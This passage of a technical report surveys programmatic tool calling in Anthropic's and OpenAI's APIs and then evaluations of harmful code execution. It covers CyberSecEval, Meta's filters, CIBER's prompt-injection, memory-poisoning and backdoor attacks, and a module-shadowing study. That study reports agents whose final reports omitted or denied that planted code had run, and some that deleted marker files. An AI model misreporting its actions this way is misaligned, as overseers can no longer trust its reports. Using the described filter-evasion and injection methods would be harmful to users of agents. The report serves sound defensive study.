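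With ordinary calls, every line enters the context window, and Claude has to add up each person's spending itself. With programmatic tool calling, it could write a script like this one, which shortens Anthropic's example:

```python
team = json.loads(await get_team_members({"department": "engineering"}))

limits = {}
for level in {person["level"] for person in team}:
    budget = json.loads(await get_budget_by_level({"level": level}))
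    limits[level] = budget["travel_limit"]

reports = await asyncio.gather(*[
    get_expenses({"user_id": person["id"], "quarter": "Q3"})
    for person in team
])

for person, report in zip(team, reports):
    spent = sum(line["amount"] for line in json.loads(report))
    if spent > limits[person["level"]]:
        print(person["name"], spent, limits[person["level"]])
```

Tool results reach the script as text, so the script uses `json.loads` to convert them into Python lists and dictionaries. It looks up the budget for each job level once, and `asyncio.gather` starts all 20 expense lookups together. The last loop adds up each person's spending and prints the names and amounts only for people who are over their limit. Claude therefore receives two or three names with their amounts. Anthropic estimates that this reduces 200 KB of expense data to 1 KB of results.

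The script, like Anthropic's own, adds up every line that `get_expenses` returns. If the tool also returned software purchases or rejected claims, the totals would be too high. Claude would be unlikely to detect the error, because the individual lines never enter its context.

A smaller version that developers can run themselves comes from Navid (2025), in *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*. It has simulated data for eight employees, and each has a limit of $5,000 unless the company has granted an exception. Here the expense tool does return other kinds of spending, but its description explains the categories and warns that only approved expenses count. Claude's script kept only approved travel expenses. Navid ran the task once with each method:

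| | Ordinary calls | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 110,473 | 15,919 |
| Time | 35.38 seconds | 34.88 seconds |
| Employees found over budget | 3 | the same 3 |
| Total for one of them, Alice Chen | $6,753.62 | $9,177.88 |
| Employees checked for an exception | 6 | 3 |

Programs used 86% fewer tokens but took almost the same time. Anthropic argues that a program with 20 calls saves at least 19 model turns, but that assumes Claude would otherwise make one call per turn. In Navid's test, Claude requested all eight expense reports in a single response without a program, so there were few turns left to save.

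The two totals for Alice Chen differ by $2,424.26. The ten expenses that Claude listed without a program do add up to $6,753.62, so it probably overlooked some lines rather than making an arithmetic error. The mistake did not affect the answer, because both totals exceed $5,000. One run is not enough to tell how often such mistakes happen.

In Navid's logs, Claude read the expense data twice with ordinary calls, at around 50,000 tokens each time. With programs, the API counted no tokens for the step in which the script requested the eight reports, because the model did nothing. Programs add a fixed overhead, though. Claude's first request used 4,134 input tokens with programs and 1,859 without, a difference of about 2,300 before any tool had run. This overhead is small compared with thousands of tokens of expense data, but it would far exceed the tokens saved on a short weather forecast.

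### Savings and extra costs

Anthropic's broader tests show the same contrast between large and small tasks. All of these figures come from the company:

| Task | Effect on tokens or cost | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research | average fell from 43,588 tokens to 27,297 (37%) | not given for this test |
| Project management with 75 tools | about 38% fewer billed input tokens | none |
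| Web research (BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA) | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | about 8% higher cost | none |
| Developers' own requests with 10 to 49 tools | typically 20% to 40% fewer tokens | not given |

The research figures date from November 2025, when Anthropic also reported that programs raised accuracy from 25.6% to 28.5% in finding internal information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark it calls GIA. These gains are small, and Anthropic gives neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. For the project-management and customer-service tests, it identifies the model only as "a production Claude model". The savings on developers' own requests may be higher than a typical developer would get, because those who turn the feature on probably have tasks that suit it.

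Anthropic also gives a rule of thumb that calling ten tools directly uses about ten times as many tokens as calling them in a program that returns a summary. That would save about 90% of the tokens, far more than in any of the tests in the table. Navid's example saved nearly as much, but it was designed to produce a lot of unnecessary data.

Anthropic published the τ²-bench result even though it counts against the service, which makes the favorable figures somewhat more credible. Each conversation turn in this benchmark needs only one or two calls, made one after the other, so a script saves little, and the developer still pays for the extra instructions and code. The independent comparisons with JSON calls also found that programs usually save tokens but don't consistently improve accuracy.

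Anthropic recommends programs for repeating a lookup over many items and for filtering or summarizing large results. It advises against them for a few calls with short results, or when Claude must reason about each result before making the next call. Developers who are unsure can measure the billed tokens on a sample of their own requests. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for the container after 1,550 free hours a month, with a minimum of five minutes. Code execution is free in requests that include the current web search or web fetch tools.

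### OpenAI's JavaScript runtime

OpenAI's service works in much the same way, but the model writes JavaScript, and the program runs in a much more limited environment. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* gives the example of a shop comparing its stock of a product with the number of units customers have requested. A program for this might read:

```javascript
const [inStock, wanted] = await Promise.all([
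  tools.get_inventory({sku: "A-17"}),
  tools.get_demand({sku: "A-17"})
]);
text(String(Math.max(wanted.requested_units - inStock.available_units, 0)));
```

`Promise.all` starts both calls together, as `asyncio.gather` does in Python. The program pauses while the shop's application looks up the figures, and then `text` outputs the shortage. In OpenAI's example, the shop has 42 units and customers want 31, so the shortage is zero.

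OpenAI runs each program in a new, isolated copy of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The two environments differ in several ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | JavaScript |
| Direct internet access | no | no |
| Files | yes, inside the container | no general filesystem |
| Starting other programs | yes, through Bash | no |
| Extra libraries | a fixed set, such as pandas for data analysis | none, and programs cannot install any |
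| Variables kept for later programs | yes, if the developer reuses the container | no |

A harmful or faulty program can do less in OpenAI's runtime. Anthropic's container is more useful for analyzing data, because a script can use statistical libraries, save a large result to a file and read it later.

Tools that a developer adds can remove much of this isolation. OpenAI lets programs call its code interpreter and a shell tool, which runs operating-system commands. A program that cannot start another program directly could therefore do so through the shell tool. Anthropic does not let scripts call its tools for operating a computer or browser, or tools from its MCP connector.

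OpenAI publishes less evidence about savings. In *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), Rogo, a customer that does financial research, reports using 21% fewer input tokens with programs at the same quality. OpenAI also says in the guide that it trained GPT-5.6 to use programmatic tool calling, so the model does not rely only on its general knowledge of JavaScript.

### Choosing which tools a program may call

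In both services, the developer controls access through a field in each tool's definition called `allowed_callers`. A company could let Claude's scripts read expenses but keep payments out of them:

```json
[
  {"name": "get_expenses",
   "allowed_callers": ["code_execution_20260120"]},
  {"name": "pay_employee",
   "allowed_callers": ["direct"]}
]
```

The value `direct` means that the model calls the tool itself. It is the default in both services, so programs can't call a tool unless the developer allows it. To do so, the developer lists the name of a version of the code execution tool in Anthropic's service, or `programmatic` in OpenAI's. The developer can also list `direct` alongside that value and let the model choose.

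According to OpenAI, only a program can call a tool marked `programmatic`. Anthropic writes that Claude "is guided to" call a tool in the permitted way, but does not promise that the service will block every other call. Each request that reaches the application has a `caller` field, which shows whether the call came directly from the model or from a script. A developer who needs a firm rule for `pay_employee` can check this field and reject any call from a script.

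The `allowed_callers` field does not limit how often a program calls a tool or what arguments it passes. Anthropic's service does not support strict mode, one of the usual checks, for tools called from programs. It also does not support the setting that stops Claude from making several calls at once.

### Writes and approvals

OpenAI advises developers to use direct calls by default for anything that changes data or needs approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". With a direct call, the model stops after naming one action and its arguments. For example, a manager can see that the call would pay Ana $400, and approve or refuse it.

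Approving payments is harder when a program makes them. If a program contains a loop that pays every employee whose claim meets certain conditions, a manager who approved it in advance would have to understand the code and predict the data, since the names and amounts may not exist until the program runs. The application could instead ask for approval each time the program pauses at a payment. OpenAI recommends this kind of check for every high-impact action, whether or not the call comes from a program. For MCP tools, OpenAI's service can pause a program until the developer's application approves the call.

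According to Anthropic, a script in its service gets a timeout error if a tool's result doesn't arrive within about four minutes, and Claude typically retries the call. A manager who took five minutes to approve a payment might then find a second request for the same payment. While the script waits, the user also can't intervene through the conversation, because the API accepts only tool results. Anthropic considers tools that need immediate user feedback a poor fit for programs.

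Instructions to the model can also help. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* suggests telling the model to ask before it makes purchases, destroys anything, changes outside systems or goes well beyond the task. It also warns against repeating such rules, because the model may then ask permission for harmless steps. A check in the application is more reliable than an instruction because it works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

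OpenAI also prefers direct calls when the final answer has to preserve citations. Even if a program returns the correct records, the model might leave out a source when it writes the answer. OpenAI therefore tells developers to test the program's output and the final answer separately.

### What the application must check

OpenAI says the application should check the arguments and permissions on every call, even when the call comes from a program that OpenAI is running. In the travel example, the application would have to confirm that the person asking is allowed to see each employee's expenses. Permission to use `get_expenses` is not enough, because a script can request the expenses of any employee whose ID it has or can guess, and a loop can do so for hundreds of employees.

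**Repeated calls.** OpenAI asks developers to make their functions idempotent where possible, so that making the same call twice has the same effect as making it once. Looking up expenses is already idempotent, but issuing a refund usually isn't. If a refund tool refused to refund the same order twice, developers could safely rerun a script that had failed after seven of its 12 refunds. Checking the order number is better than checking the ID of the tool call, since a new attempt may have a new ID. Navid advises developers to let programs call a tool only if repeated calls are safe.

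**Tool results.** Anthropic warns that tool results can contain any text, including code that could do harm if a program runs it. For example, an employee might enter Python code as a merchant's name. The travel script would not run this code because `json.loads` only reads data. A script that parsed the same text with Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, might execute it. The container would block the code from the internet, but the code could still call any tool the developer had made available to scripts.

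A prompt injection in a merchant's name would work differently, because it has to reach the model. Programs offer some protection, since expense lines enter Claude's context window only if the script prints them. But if the script printed the merchants' names, Claude would read the hidden instructions.

### Three places to run the code

Developers can also build programmatic tool calling themselves. Anthropic compares its managed service with two ways to do this:

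| Option | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's application runs the code directly | little extra work, full control | the code runs outside a sandbox |
| The developer runs the code in their own sandbox | full control, with limits such as no outgoing network traffic | difficult to build and maintain |
| Anthropic runs the code | no infrastructure to manage | works only with supported models and platforms |

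Anthropic warns that running the code directly means running "untrusted code outside of a sandbox", and that tool calls can allow code injection. It recommends this option only if the application can safely run arbitrary code, which few business applications can. The script might have access to the company's passwords and database connections, and could then read the database without calling `get_expenses`.

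A separate sandbox keeps the script away from those connections. Each tool call then has to pass from the sandbox to the application, where the developer can inspect it. Building this channel and keeping it secure is a large part of the developer's extra work. Anthropic's managed service includes such a channel, but the developer still has to write the checks on the calls.

Anthropic keeps data from its containers, including files and output, for up to 30 days, so its service is not eligible for the company's zero-data-retention arrangement. A customer that cannot accept this would need to run its own sandbox or use another provider. OpenAI's service can work with zero data retention, though this also depends on the model and tools in the request.

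## Tests of harmful code: Meta's Llama 3 evaluations and CIBER

Tests published since 2024 show that models don't reliably refuse to write harmful code, which makes the limits that an executor places on a program more important. The reported rates depend heavily on how each test defines and detects harm. When Meta tested Llama 3, another model read the code that Llama 3 wrote. CIBER, a benchmark from February 2026, runs the code and checks what it did to the computer.

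### The interpreter-abuse test

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, introduced a test of interpreter abuse with 500 requests for harmful code, 100 in each of five categories:

| Category | Aim of the requested code |
|---|---|
| Container escape | reach files or run commands outside the isolated system |
| Privilege escalation | gain more rights than the current user has |
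| Reflected attacks | use the interpreter to attack other computers |
| Post-exploitation | keep a harmful program running after a restart or logout |
| Social engineering | deceive people, for example with fraudulent messages |

The model answers each prompt, and a second model, the judge, decides whether the answer complies or refuses. Nobody runs the code. Bhatt and colleagues chose this design because running live attacks is risky and expensive, and a test without an interpreter is easier to use elsewhere. The drawback is that a program can count as compliance even if it would not have worked.

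The models tested in early 2024 complied with 35% of the requests on average. That figure is somewhat uncertain because some prompts contain contradictory instructions. One combines a request for a sandbox escape with a requirement that the code not be harmful, so it is unclear what would count as complying.

The test also has no harmless requests for comparison, so a model that refused to write any code would get a perfect score. Bhatt and colleagues did measure false refusals for a different risk, general help with cyberattacks, and found that one Code Llama model refused 70% of harmless prompts that sounded suspicious.

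### Llama 3's results

Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports that the 405B model complied with 10.4% of the malicious interpreter prompts and the 70B model with 3.8%. But *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), also from Meta, gives a rate of 1% for the 405B model and 0.8% for GPT-4 Turbo. Both papers used CyberSecEval's interpreter prompts, and neither explains the tenfold difference. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is uneven because OpenAI's model had its own safeguards, while Meta tested Llama 3 without any filters.

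Text prompt injections succeeded against the 405B model 21.7% of the time. CyberSecEval uses the term broadly, so its 251 test cases include attempts by users to override the developer's instructions as well as instructions hidden in data. In a typical case, the system prompt contains a secret word and the user tries to get the model to reveal it.

A judge model then checks whether the forbidden content appears in the reply. In one case, an email contains hidden instructions to print employee records and send them to an outside address, but the judge only checks whether the records appear in the reply. The 21.7% therefore measures how often an injection got Llama 3 to write forbidden content, not how often one would make it call a tool.

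Meta also measured how often Llama 3 broke its safety policy when using tools, and how often it refused harmless requests. These figures cover only web search. The 405B model broke the policy much less often than one unnamed rival and refused harmless requests slightly more often. The tests are internal to Meta, so outsiders cannot repeat them. The lack of figures for the Python interpreter is a significant gap for a design in which one interpreter executes every tool call.

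Meta's testers found some attacks specific to tools. For example, a user could ask for several tools at once, one of them for a harmful purpose, and early versions of Llama 3 might call them all. Attackers can also reword a request after a refusal, but the interpreter-abuse test does not cover this because it uses single prompts.

### Three filters

Meta released three filters with the models, and each looks for something different:

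| | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard | Code Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for | unsafe requests and responses, including interpreter abuse | attempts to override instructions | insecure code |
| Method | a language model with 8 billion parameters | a classifier with 86 million parameters | static analysis, which examines code without running it |
| Share caught | 88.4% of unsafe responses in tool use | 71.4% of indirect injections | 79% of insecure code |
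| False alarms | 17.6% of safe responses | 1% of harmless inputs | 4% of its alarms |

Meta's documentation, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes the first of these filters as a version of Llama 3.1 8B that labels text safe or unsafe and names the type of harm. To train it on interpreter abuse, Meta had one model write safe and unsafe requests and another, without safety training, write code that complied with them. Meta chose safe examples that were nearly unsafe so that the filter would learn not to flag everything suspicious.

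On responses involving tools, Llama Guard 3 caught 88.4% of unsafe responses (recall) and wrongly flagged 17.6% of safe ones (false-positive rate). Of the responses it flagged, 77.4% were unsafe (precision).

These rates look quite good until unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose a service produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are unsafe:

| | Unsafe outputs | Safe outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 174 | 183 |
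| Not flagged | 1 | 816 | 817 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

If 10 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, the filter catches about 9 of them (0.884 × 10) and raises about 174 false alarms (0.176 × 990). Only about 5% of its alarms are correct, compared with 77.4% in Meta's test, because precision, unlike recall and the false-positive rate, depends on how common unsafe outputs are. Meta's three figures imply that about 41% of the responses in its test were unsafe, far more than most services would see.

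False alarms also add up when an agent makes many calls. If the filter checked ten safe calls and its errors were independent, it would have an 86% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A developer who blocked every flagged call would interrupt most tasks of that length. If a person reviewed the flagged calls instead, they would have to check about 20 of them for each real problem.

The false-alarm rate for interpreter abuse alone may be lower. Meta separately reports rates of 12.5% for interpreter abuse and 17.4% for search. At 12.5%, the filter would still raise about 124 false alarms in the example. If the safe test cases were as difficult as those in the training data, ordinary requests would trigger fewer false alarms. A developer can also reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score, but the filter will then miss more unsafe outputs.

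Compliance with the interpreter-abuse prompts fell to zero when Llama Guard 3 was switched on. This result overstates the protection, because Meta had trained the filter for this type of attack and the test used fixed prompts. Wan and colleagues expect real attackers to find ways around both the filter and the model, and they consider a secure sandbox the first priority.

Prompt Guard is a filter that reads text before it reaches the model. It caught 99.5% of injections drawn from the same source as its training data, but only 71.4% of the indirect injections in CyberSecEval. The drop matters because attackers have no reason to limit themselves to familiar examples. They can also download Prompt Guard and try different wordings until one gets through. Meta recommends training the filter further on an application's own data before using it.

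Code Shield looks for common security mistakes rather than malicious programs, despite its name. It compares code with about 190 patterns of these mistakes, such as building a database query from untrusted text. Llama 3 405B made such mistakes in 38.6% of the tests that asked it to write a program. Code Shield's detector found 79% of the insecure code in a hand-labelled sample, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

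A script that deletes every customer record might contain none of these mistakes. Young and Moody (2026) warn in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* that researchers often confuse whether a model refuses to write malicious code with whether its code for a harmless request contains security flaws.

Meta has since updated the filters. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines Code Shield with a newer Prompt Guard and an experimental check of an agent's reasoning for signs that an injection has changed its goal. Llama Guard 4 still has a category for interpreter abuse, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025).

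### Tests that run the code

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already tested agents by running harmful code. It gave them risky tasks in a container and used scripts to check the results. If the task was to delete a system file, for instance, a script looked for the file afterwards. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, from file deletion to weak program logic. Agents rejected harmful operations less often when the request was in ordinary language than when it contained the code itself.

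*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested the interpreters that OpenAI and Google host. Its 1,260 prompts ask for programs that use a lot of processor time, memory or disk space, and most give an innocent-sounding reason. Seven models refused between 0.5% and 7.1% of them. OpenAI's o4-mini refused most often but also completed the most tasks (70.2%).

These low refusal rates are less alarming than they seem. Chua kept the requests within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, so a completed task might do no damage. Some prompts, such as one to create a million small data tables, could easily come from an engineer testing a server, and it isn't clear that a model should refuse them.

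### CIBER

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) combines RedCode's 25 scenarios with attacks that reach the model in different ways. It tests two agents, OpenInterpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter. OpenInterpreter runs the model's code directly on the computer and has no safety filter of its own. OpenCodeInterpreter checks the code for forbidden operations, runs it in a sandbox, and cleans the output.

OpenInterpreter used three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. OpenCodeInterpreter used three small models trained for it, two based on Code Llama and one on DeepSeek-Coder. Ba and colleagues also connected GPT-3.5 Turbo to OpenCodeInterpreter to compare the agents running the same model.

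The four types of attack assume that the attacker controls different parts of the system:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | the user's message | makes a harmful request in persuasive wording |
| Indirect prompt injection | the generated code or a tool's output | replaces it with harmful code |
| Memory poisoning | the conversation history | adds false exchanges in which the assistant obeyed harmful requests |
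| Prompt-based backdoor | the system prompt | adds a harmful rule that a certain phrase activates |

Ba and colleagues wrote each harmful task in three forms: an ordinary request, a step-by-step description of the code, and the code itself. With 30 variations of each scenario, the total was 57,000 tests.

CIBER scores each test using the agent's response and the state of the container. Scripts compare files with their originals and check which programs are running. If the harmful change occurred, the attack gets 3 points, whatever the agent wrote. An agent that replies "Sorry, I cannot do that" but deletes the file anyway has failed. If the agent agreed but nothing changed, the attack gets 1 point as an attempt. The attack gets 0 if the agent refused or did not obtain what the attacker wanted.

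This is a clear improvement on judging the model's words, but the published rule doesn't fit every scenario. Under that rule, printing a secret file should count only as an attempt, because it changes nothing on the computer. Yet Ba and colleagues report high success rates for reading sensitive files, which suggests that output alone was enough to count as success in some cases.

A successful attack also means only that the harmful effect occurred inside the test container. The same effect might not matter in a service that discards the container afterwards, but it could do serious damage on someone's own laptop.

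The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the harmful task was in ordinary language. The last column, which leaves out the backdoor, is calculated from the others:

| Agent and model | Direct | Indirect | Memory | Backdoor | All four | Without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenInterpreter, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 69.6% | 87.1% | 28.5% | 63.2% | 74.7% |
| OpenInterpreter, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 59.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
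| OpenInterpreter, GPT-5-mini | 56.3% | 58.3% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 48.0% | 59.4% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.0% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 67.1% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, Code Llama 7B | 54.3% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% | 68.4% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, Code Llama 13B | 55.3% | 78.8% | 74.0% | 2.4% | 52.6% | 69.4% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, DeepSeek 6.7B | 50.4% | 79.1% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 65.7% |

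Overall, 56.3% of the attacks succeeded and CIBER classed 11.3% as rejections. Memory poisoning worked best on average (73.3%), followed by indirect injection (71.8%), direct injection (59.4%) and the backdoor (20.3%).

The backdoor results strongly affect the overall averages. The three small models almost never followed the hidden rule, even when its trigger phrase appeared, probably because it was too complicated for them. Ba and colleagues conclude that models trained for OpenCodeInterpreter are safer when used with it than a general model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the backdoor results, though, GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better than both Code Llama models.

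The same problem affects their suggestion that more capable models can be easier to attack. GPT-4o has a worse overall score than GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenInterpreter, but a slightly better one without the backdoor. Its direct-injection rate is 2.8 points higher, but with 750 tests per model, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The form of the request also affected how often attacks succeeded. Across the six main combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time with a step-by-step description, 55.6% with an ordinary request and 48.4% with code. Ba and colleagues attribute the difference to disguise, since a description contains no code for a filter to recognize.

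Disguise explains only part of the difference. For direct injections, descriptions succeeded 16.5 percentage points more often than ordinary requests but were rejected only 3.1 points less often. Most of the gain came from harmful tasks that the agent would otherwise have tried and failed to complete, so the descriptions were probably also better instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the pattern, since on OpenInterpreter it was most vulnerable when the direct request contained the code itself (90.0%).

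Agents were better at stopping openly destructive operations than at recognizing weak cryptography or an inappropriate request to read a file. Weak cryptography is a flaw in the code, so CIBER's overall rate mixes the two problems that Young and Moody distinguish.

### Separating the model from the surrounding system

Comparing the two agents' averages would not show which design is safer, because most of their models were different. Ba and colleagues therefore ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on both. Since the model was the same, any difference should come from the surrounding system:

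| Attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenInterpreter | OpenCodeInterpreter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 67.5% | 62.0% | −5.5 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 69.6% | 72.4% | +2.8 |
| Memory poisoning | 87.1% | 66.9% | −20.2 |
| Prompt-based backdoor | 28.5% | 38.0% | +9.5 |
| **All four** | 63.2% | 60.0% | −3.2 |

OpenCodeInterpreter helped a lot against memory poisoning, which Ba and colleagues say is because it isolates code from the conversation history. It did worse against two of the four attacks, so they are too generous in calling its design a "safety floor".

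The indirect injection results do not compare the two agents fairly, because the attack worked differently on each. On OpenInterpreter, the researchers put harmful code in a tool's output, which ran only if the model wrote it out again. On OpenCodeInterpreter, they replaced the code the model had written. This left the model no opportunity to refuse, so the test measured only the sandbox and the code checker.

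That makes it an informative test of those two protections. Harmful code went straight to the executor, and between 72.4% and 79.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The protections therefore stopped at most about a quarter of them. As expected, the form of the original request made almost no difference. Code Llama 7B's success rate, for example, was 75.7% for all three forms.

Changing the model made a much larger difference than changing the agent. On OpenInterpreter, the overall success rate ranged from 69.3% with GPT-4o to 48.0% with GPT-5-mini, while the two agents differed by 3.2 points. GPT-5-mini also had the highest rejection rate, at 22.5%. Ba and colleagues attribute this to the model's scale, but GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, so its safety training is a more likely reason.

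One model shared by both agents is weak evidence about agent design in general. The researchers also had to write extra software to connect GPT-3.5 Turbo to OpenCodeInterpreter, and they tested that combination only with ordinary requests. A better experiment would run every model on both agents with the same attacks.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The tests differ in what they run and in what they count as harm:

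| | CyberSecEval 2 | CIRCLE | CIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | a model alone | models with hosted interpreters | models inside two agents |
| Attacker's access | one user message | one user message | message, history, code or tool output, or system prompt |
| Code runs | no | yes | yes |
| Basis of the verdict | a model reads the response | a model reads the response and the output | scripts check the container, along with the response |

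Researchers paid more attention to the system around the model, and to attackers who don't simply type a request. RedCode already checked the computer itself in 2024, so this was not new in 2026. CIBER's main additions were attacks through other parts of the system and a comparison of one model on two agents.

The difference between 10.4% for Llama 3 405B and 56.3% in CIBER does not show that models became more dangerous, because CIBER did not test Llama 3, used more varied attacks, and counted completed effects instead of compliant code. CyberSecEval's 21.7% for prompt injection also cannot be compared with CIBER's 71.8% for indirect injection, because CyberSecEval counts forbidden text while CIBER counts the effects of harmful code. Young and Moody reviewed 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, including CyberSecEval, RedCode and CIRCLE, and concluded that their refusal rates are not directly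 comparable.

CIBER tested three OpenAI models on the same agent, which provides the best evidence of change over time. The newest model resisted attacks better, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. That model dates from 2025, so these rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

CIBER also does not show how much filters such as Llama Guard 3 would help, because Ba and colleagues did not test any. They recommend checking the purpose of each request, marking data from tools as untrusted and signing the conversation history to prevent forgery, but did not test these measures either.

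A newer benchmark, *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), covers six widely used or openly available coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its checks run outside the agent's environment after the agent has stopped, so they don't rely on the agent's own report of what it did. They also test whether the agent completed the user's legitimate task, so an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing to do anything, as it could in CyberSecEval's interpreter test and CIBER.

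## Harm through the workspace and the executor: two studies of 2026

Every attack in CIBER exposed the agent to a harmful request or harmful code. But an agent can also do damage when the user's request is innocent and the model gets no hidden instructions to misbehave. Ordinary code may load a bad file in the agent's working folder, or a fault in the executor may let a call do more than it should.

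### How Python chooses which file to load

A Python program loads ready-made code with an `import` statement, which names a module. Python looks for that name in a list of folders, in order, and takes the first match. According to *The initialization of the sys.path module search path*, a page in Python's documentation, the first folder on the list is the one that contains the script, or the current folder if there is no script file. The standard library, the large set of modules that comes with Python, is further down. Suppose a folder contains these two files:

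```text
analysis.py    includes the line "import random"
random.py      written by somebody else
```

When `analysis.py` runs, Python loads the local `random.py` instead of the standard library's `random` module. This is called module shadowing. Loading a module also runs its code, with all the permissions of the program that imported it. If the local file then re-exports everything in the standard module, the program works as usual, without an error.

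Shadowing often happens by accident, because beginners like to name a practice file after the module they are learning. Stinner (2022), in *Add -P command line option to not add sys.path[0]*, called the search order convenient but also a threat to security. Python's developers had discussed the order for 11 years without agreeing to change it. In the same discussion, a developer who works on VS Code's Python support described users whose shadowing files did unexpected things, such as deleting other files, when the editor ran a code checker. The discussion led to an optional setting in Python 3.11, but the default stayed the same.

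Python's own install manager had this problem in version 26.0. *CVE-2026-5271* (2026), an entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records that a user who ran an ordinary command such as `pip` from an attacker's folder could load the attacker's module.

### Ninety trials with a planted file

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, tested how agents deal with such a file. Each trial began in a virtual machine that had no network access and contained a data file and a small Python file with the same name as a standard module. The agent received a one-sentence request to process the data. The planted file contained no instructions to the model. When Python loaded it, it wrote a harmless marker file and then supplied the real module's functions.

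In the direct condition, the planted file was named after a module that programs for this kind of task usually import directly. In the indirect condition, it was named after a module that another library usually loads, so an agent could run the planted code without writing that name. Each of fifteen models had three trials per condition, for a total of 90 trials. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files, and the planted code counted as having run only if both this record and the command log confirmed it.

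| | Direct (45 trials) | Indirect (45 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looked at the planted file first | 40 | 40 |
| Agent wrote an import of the shadowed module | 41 | 8 |
| Agent recognized the shadowing in time | 22 | 7 |
| Planted code ran | 23 (51%) | 39 (87%) |

The difference between 51% and 87% is too large to be due to chance. Agents read the file equally often in both conditions, but in the indirect one they also had to work out that a routine library would load it. The code ran within ten steps in 56 of the 62 affected trials, and in 45 of them it ran again later.

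The planted code ran less often when the agent had explicitly recognized the shadowing, but it still ran in 10 of those 29 trials, compared with 52 of the other 61. In three of the 10, the agent triggered the code during a deliberate test. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, first isolated Python from the folder but later imported the suspicious module to check its theory. In another trial, Qwen3.8-Max wrote that it should not run the file and then used a library that loaded it.

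What the agents did mattered more than what they wrote:

| Precaution | Trials | Planted code ran |
|---|---|---|
| Effective throughout | 25 | 0 |
| Isolated only some runs of Python | 25 | 22 |
| None | 40 | 40 |

The zero in the first row is true almost by definition, because the researchers called a precaution effective only if it removed something the planted code needed to run. The second row is more informative because it shows that a single careless command can undo any number of careful ones.

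GPT-6 Astra was the only model to avoid the planted code in all six of its trials. It never mentioned the danger and ran Python from outside the folder each time. This may have been habit, or the model may have recognized the danger in reasoning that the researchers could not see, since models differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal. In two trials, Grok 4.6 avoided the code because its solutions didn't load the module. Three trials per model in each condition are too few to rank the models.

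It is also hard to know how well the percentages would apply to real work. The tests used one simple agent program on a machine with few libraries and no internet connection. Agents may have detected that they were in a test and acted more cautiously than usual. A real project could also contain thousands of files, which would make a planted one harder to notice.

### What the agents reported

In 49 of the 62 trials in which the planted code ran, the agent's final report did not mention the problem. Of the 13 reports that did, three denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs in those trials. The agent in the trial with 19 runs was GLM-5.3. At most 10 of the 62 reports (16%) were therefore accurate on this point.

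Most of the agents that left the problem out of their final reports had shown some awareness of a risk. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent wrote something at some stage that showed such awareness, for example that the file had an odd side effect, so at least 33 of the reports that omitted the problem came from these agents. They weren't necessarily hiding it, because a model asked to process some data might consider a strange file irrelevant to the answer. But the user would still receive a good answer with no warning. The final report is text that the model generates, like its other answers, and not a log that the executor keeps.

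The files left at the end are weak evidence too, because the agent can change them. Of the 62 markers, agents deleted six and overwrote four. GPT-5.6-Luna deleted the marker in one trial and replaced it with a summary of its work in another. The opposite error occurred in one trial, when the planted code never ran but the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been.

A check that only looked for a file in that place at the end would have given the wrong answer in 7 of the 90 trials. It could do worse in a real incident, because the investigator would not know which file to look for, as Yang and colleagues did. Code that read a password and sent it elsewhere might not change any files at all.

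The researchers recommend that the software around the model check each command before it runs, enforce limits on execution, and compare final reports with independent records. They did not test whether these measures work or how much they interfere with ordinary tasks.

Python already has two options that limit where it looks for modules, both described in *Command line and environment* in its documentation. The `-P` option leaves out the script's folder or the current folder. The stricter isolated mode, `-I`, also ignores the user's own packages and Python's environment settings. Some agents in the study chose isolated mode themselves, but the researchers never imposed it, so the trials do not show how well it would work as a fixed rule. It would cause problems for the many projects that depend on importing modules from their own folder.

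### Remote code execution before 2026

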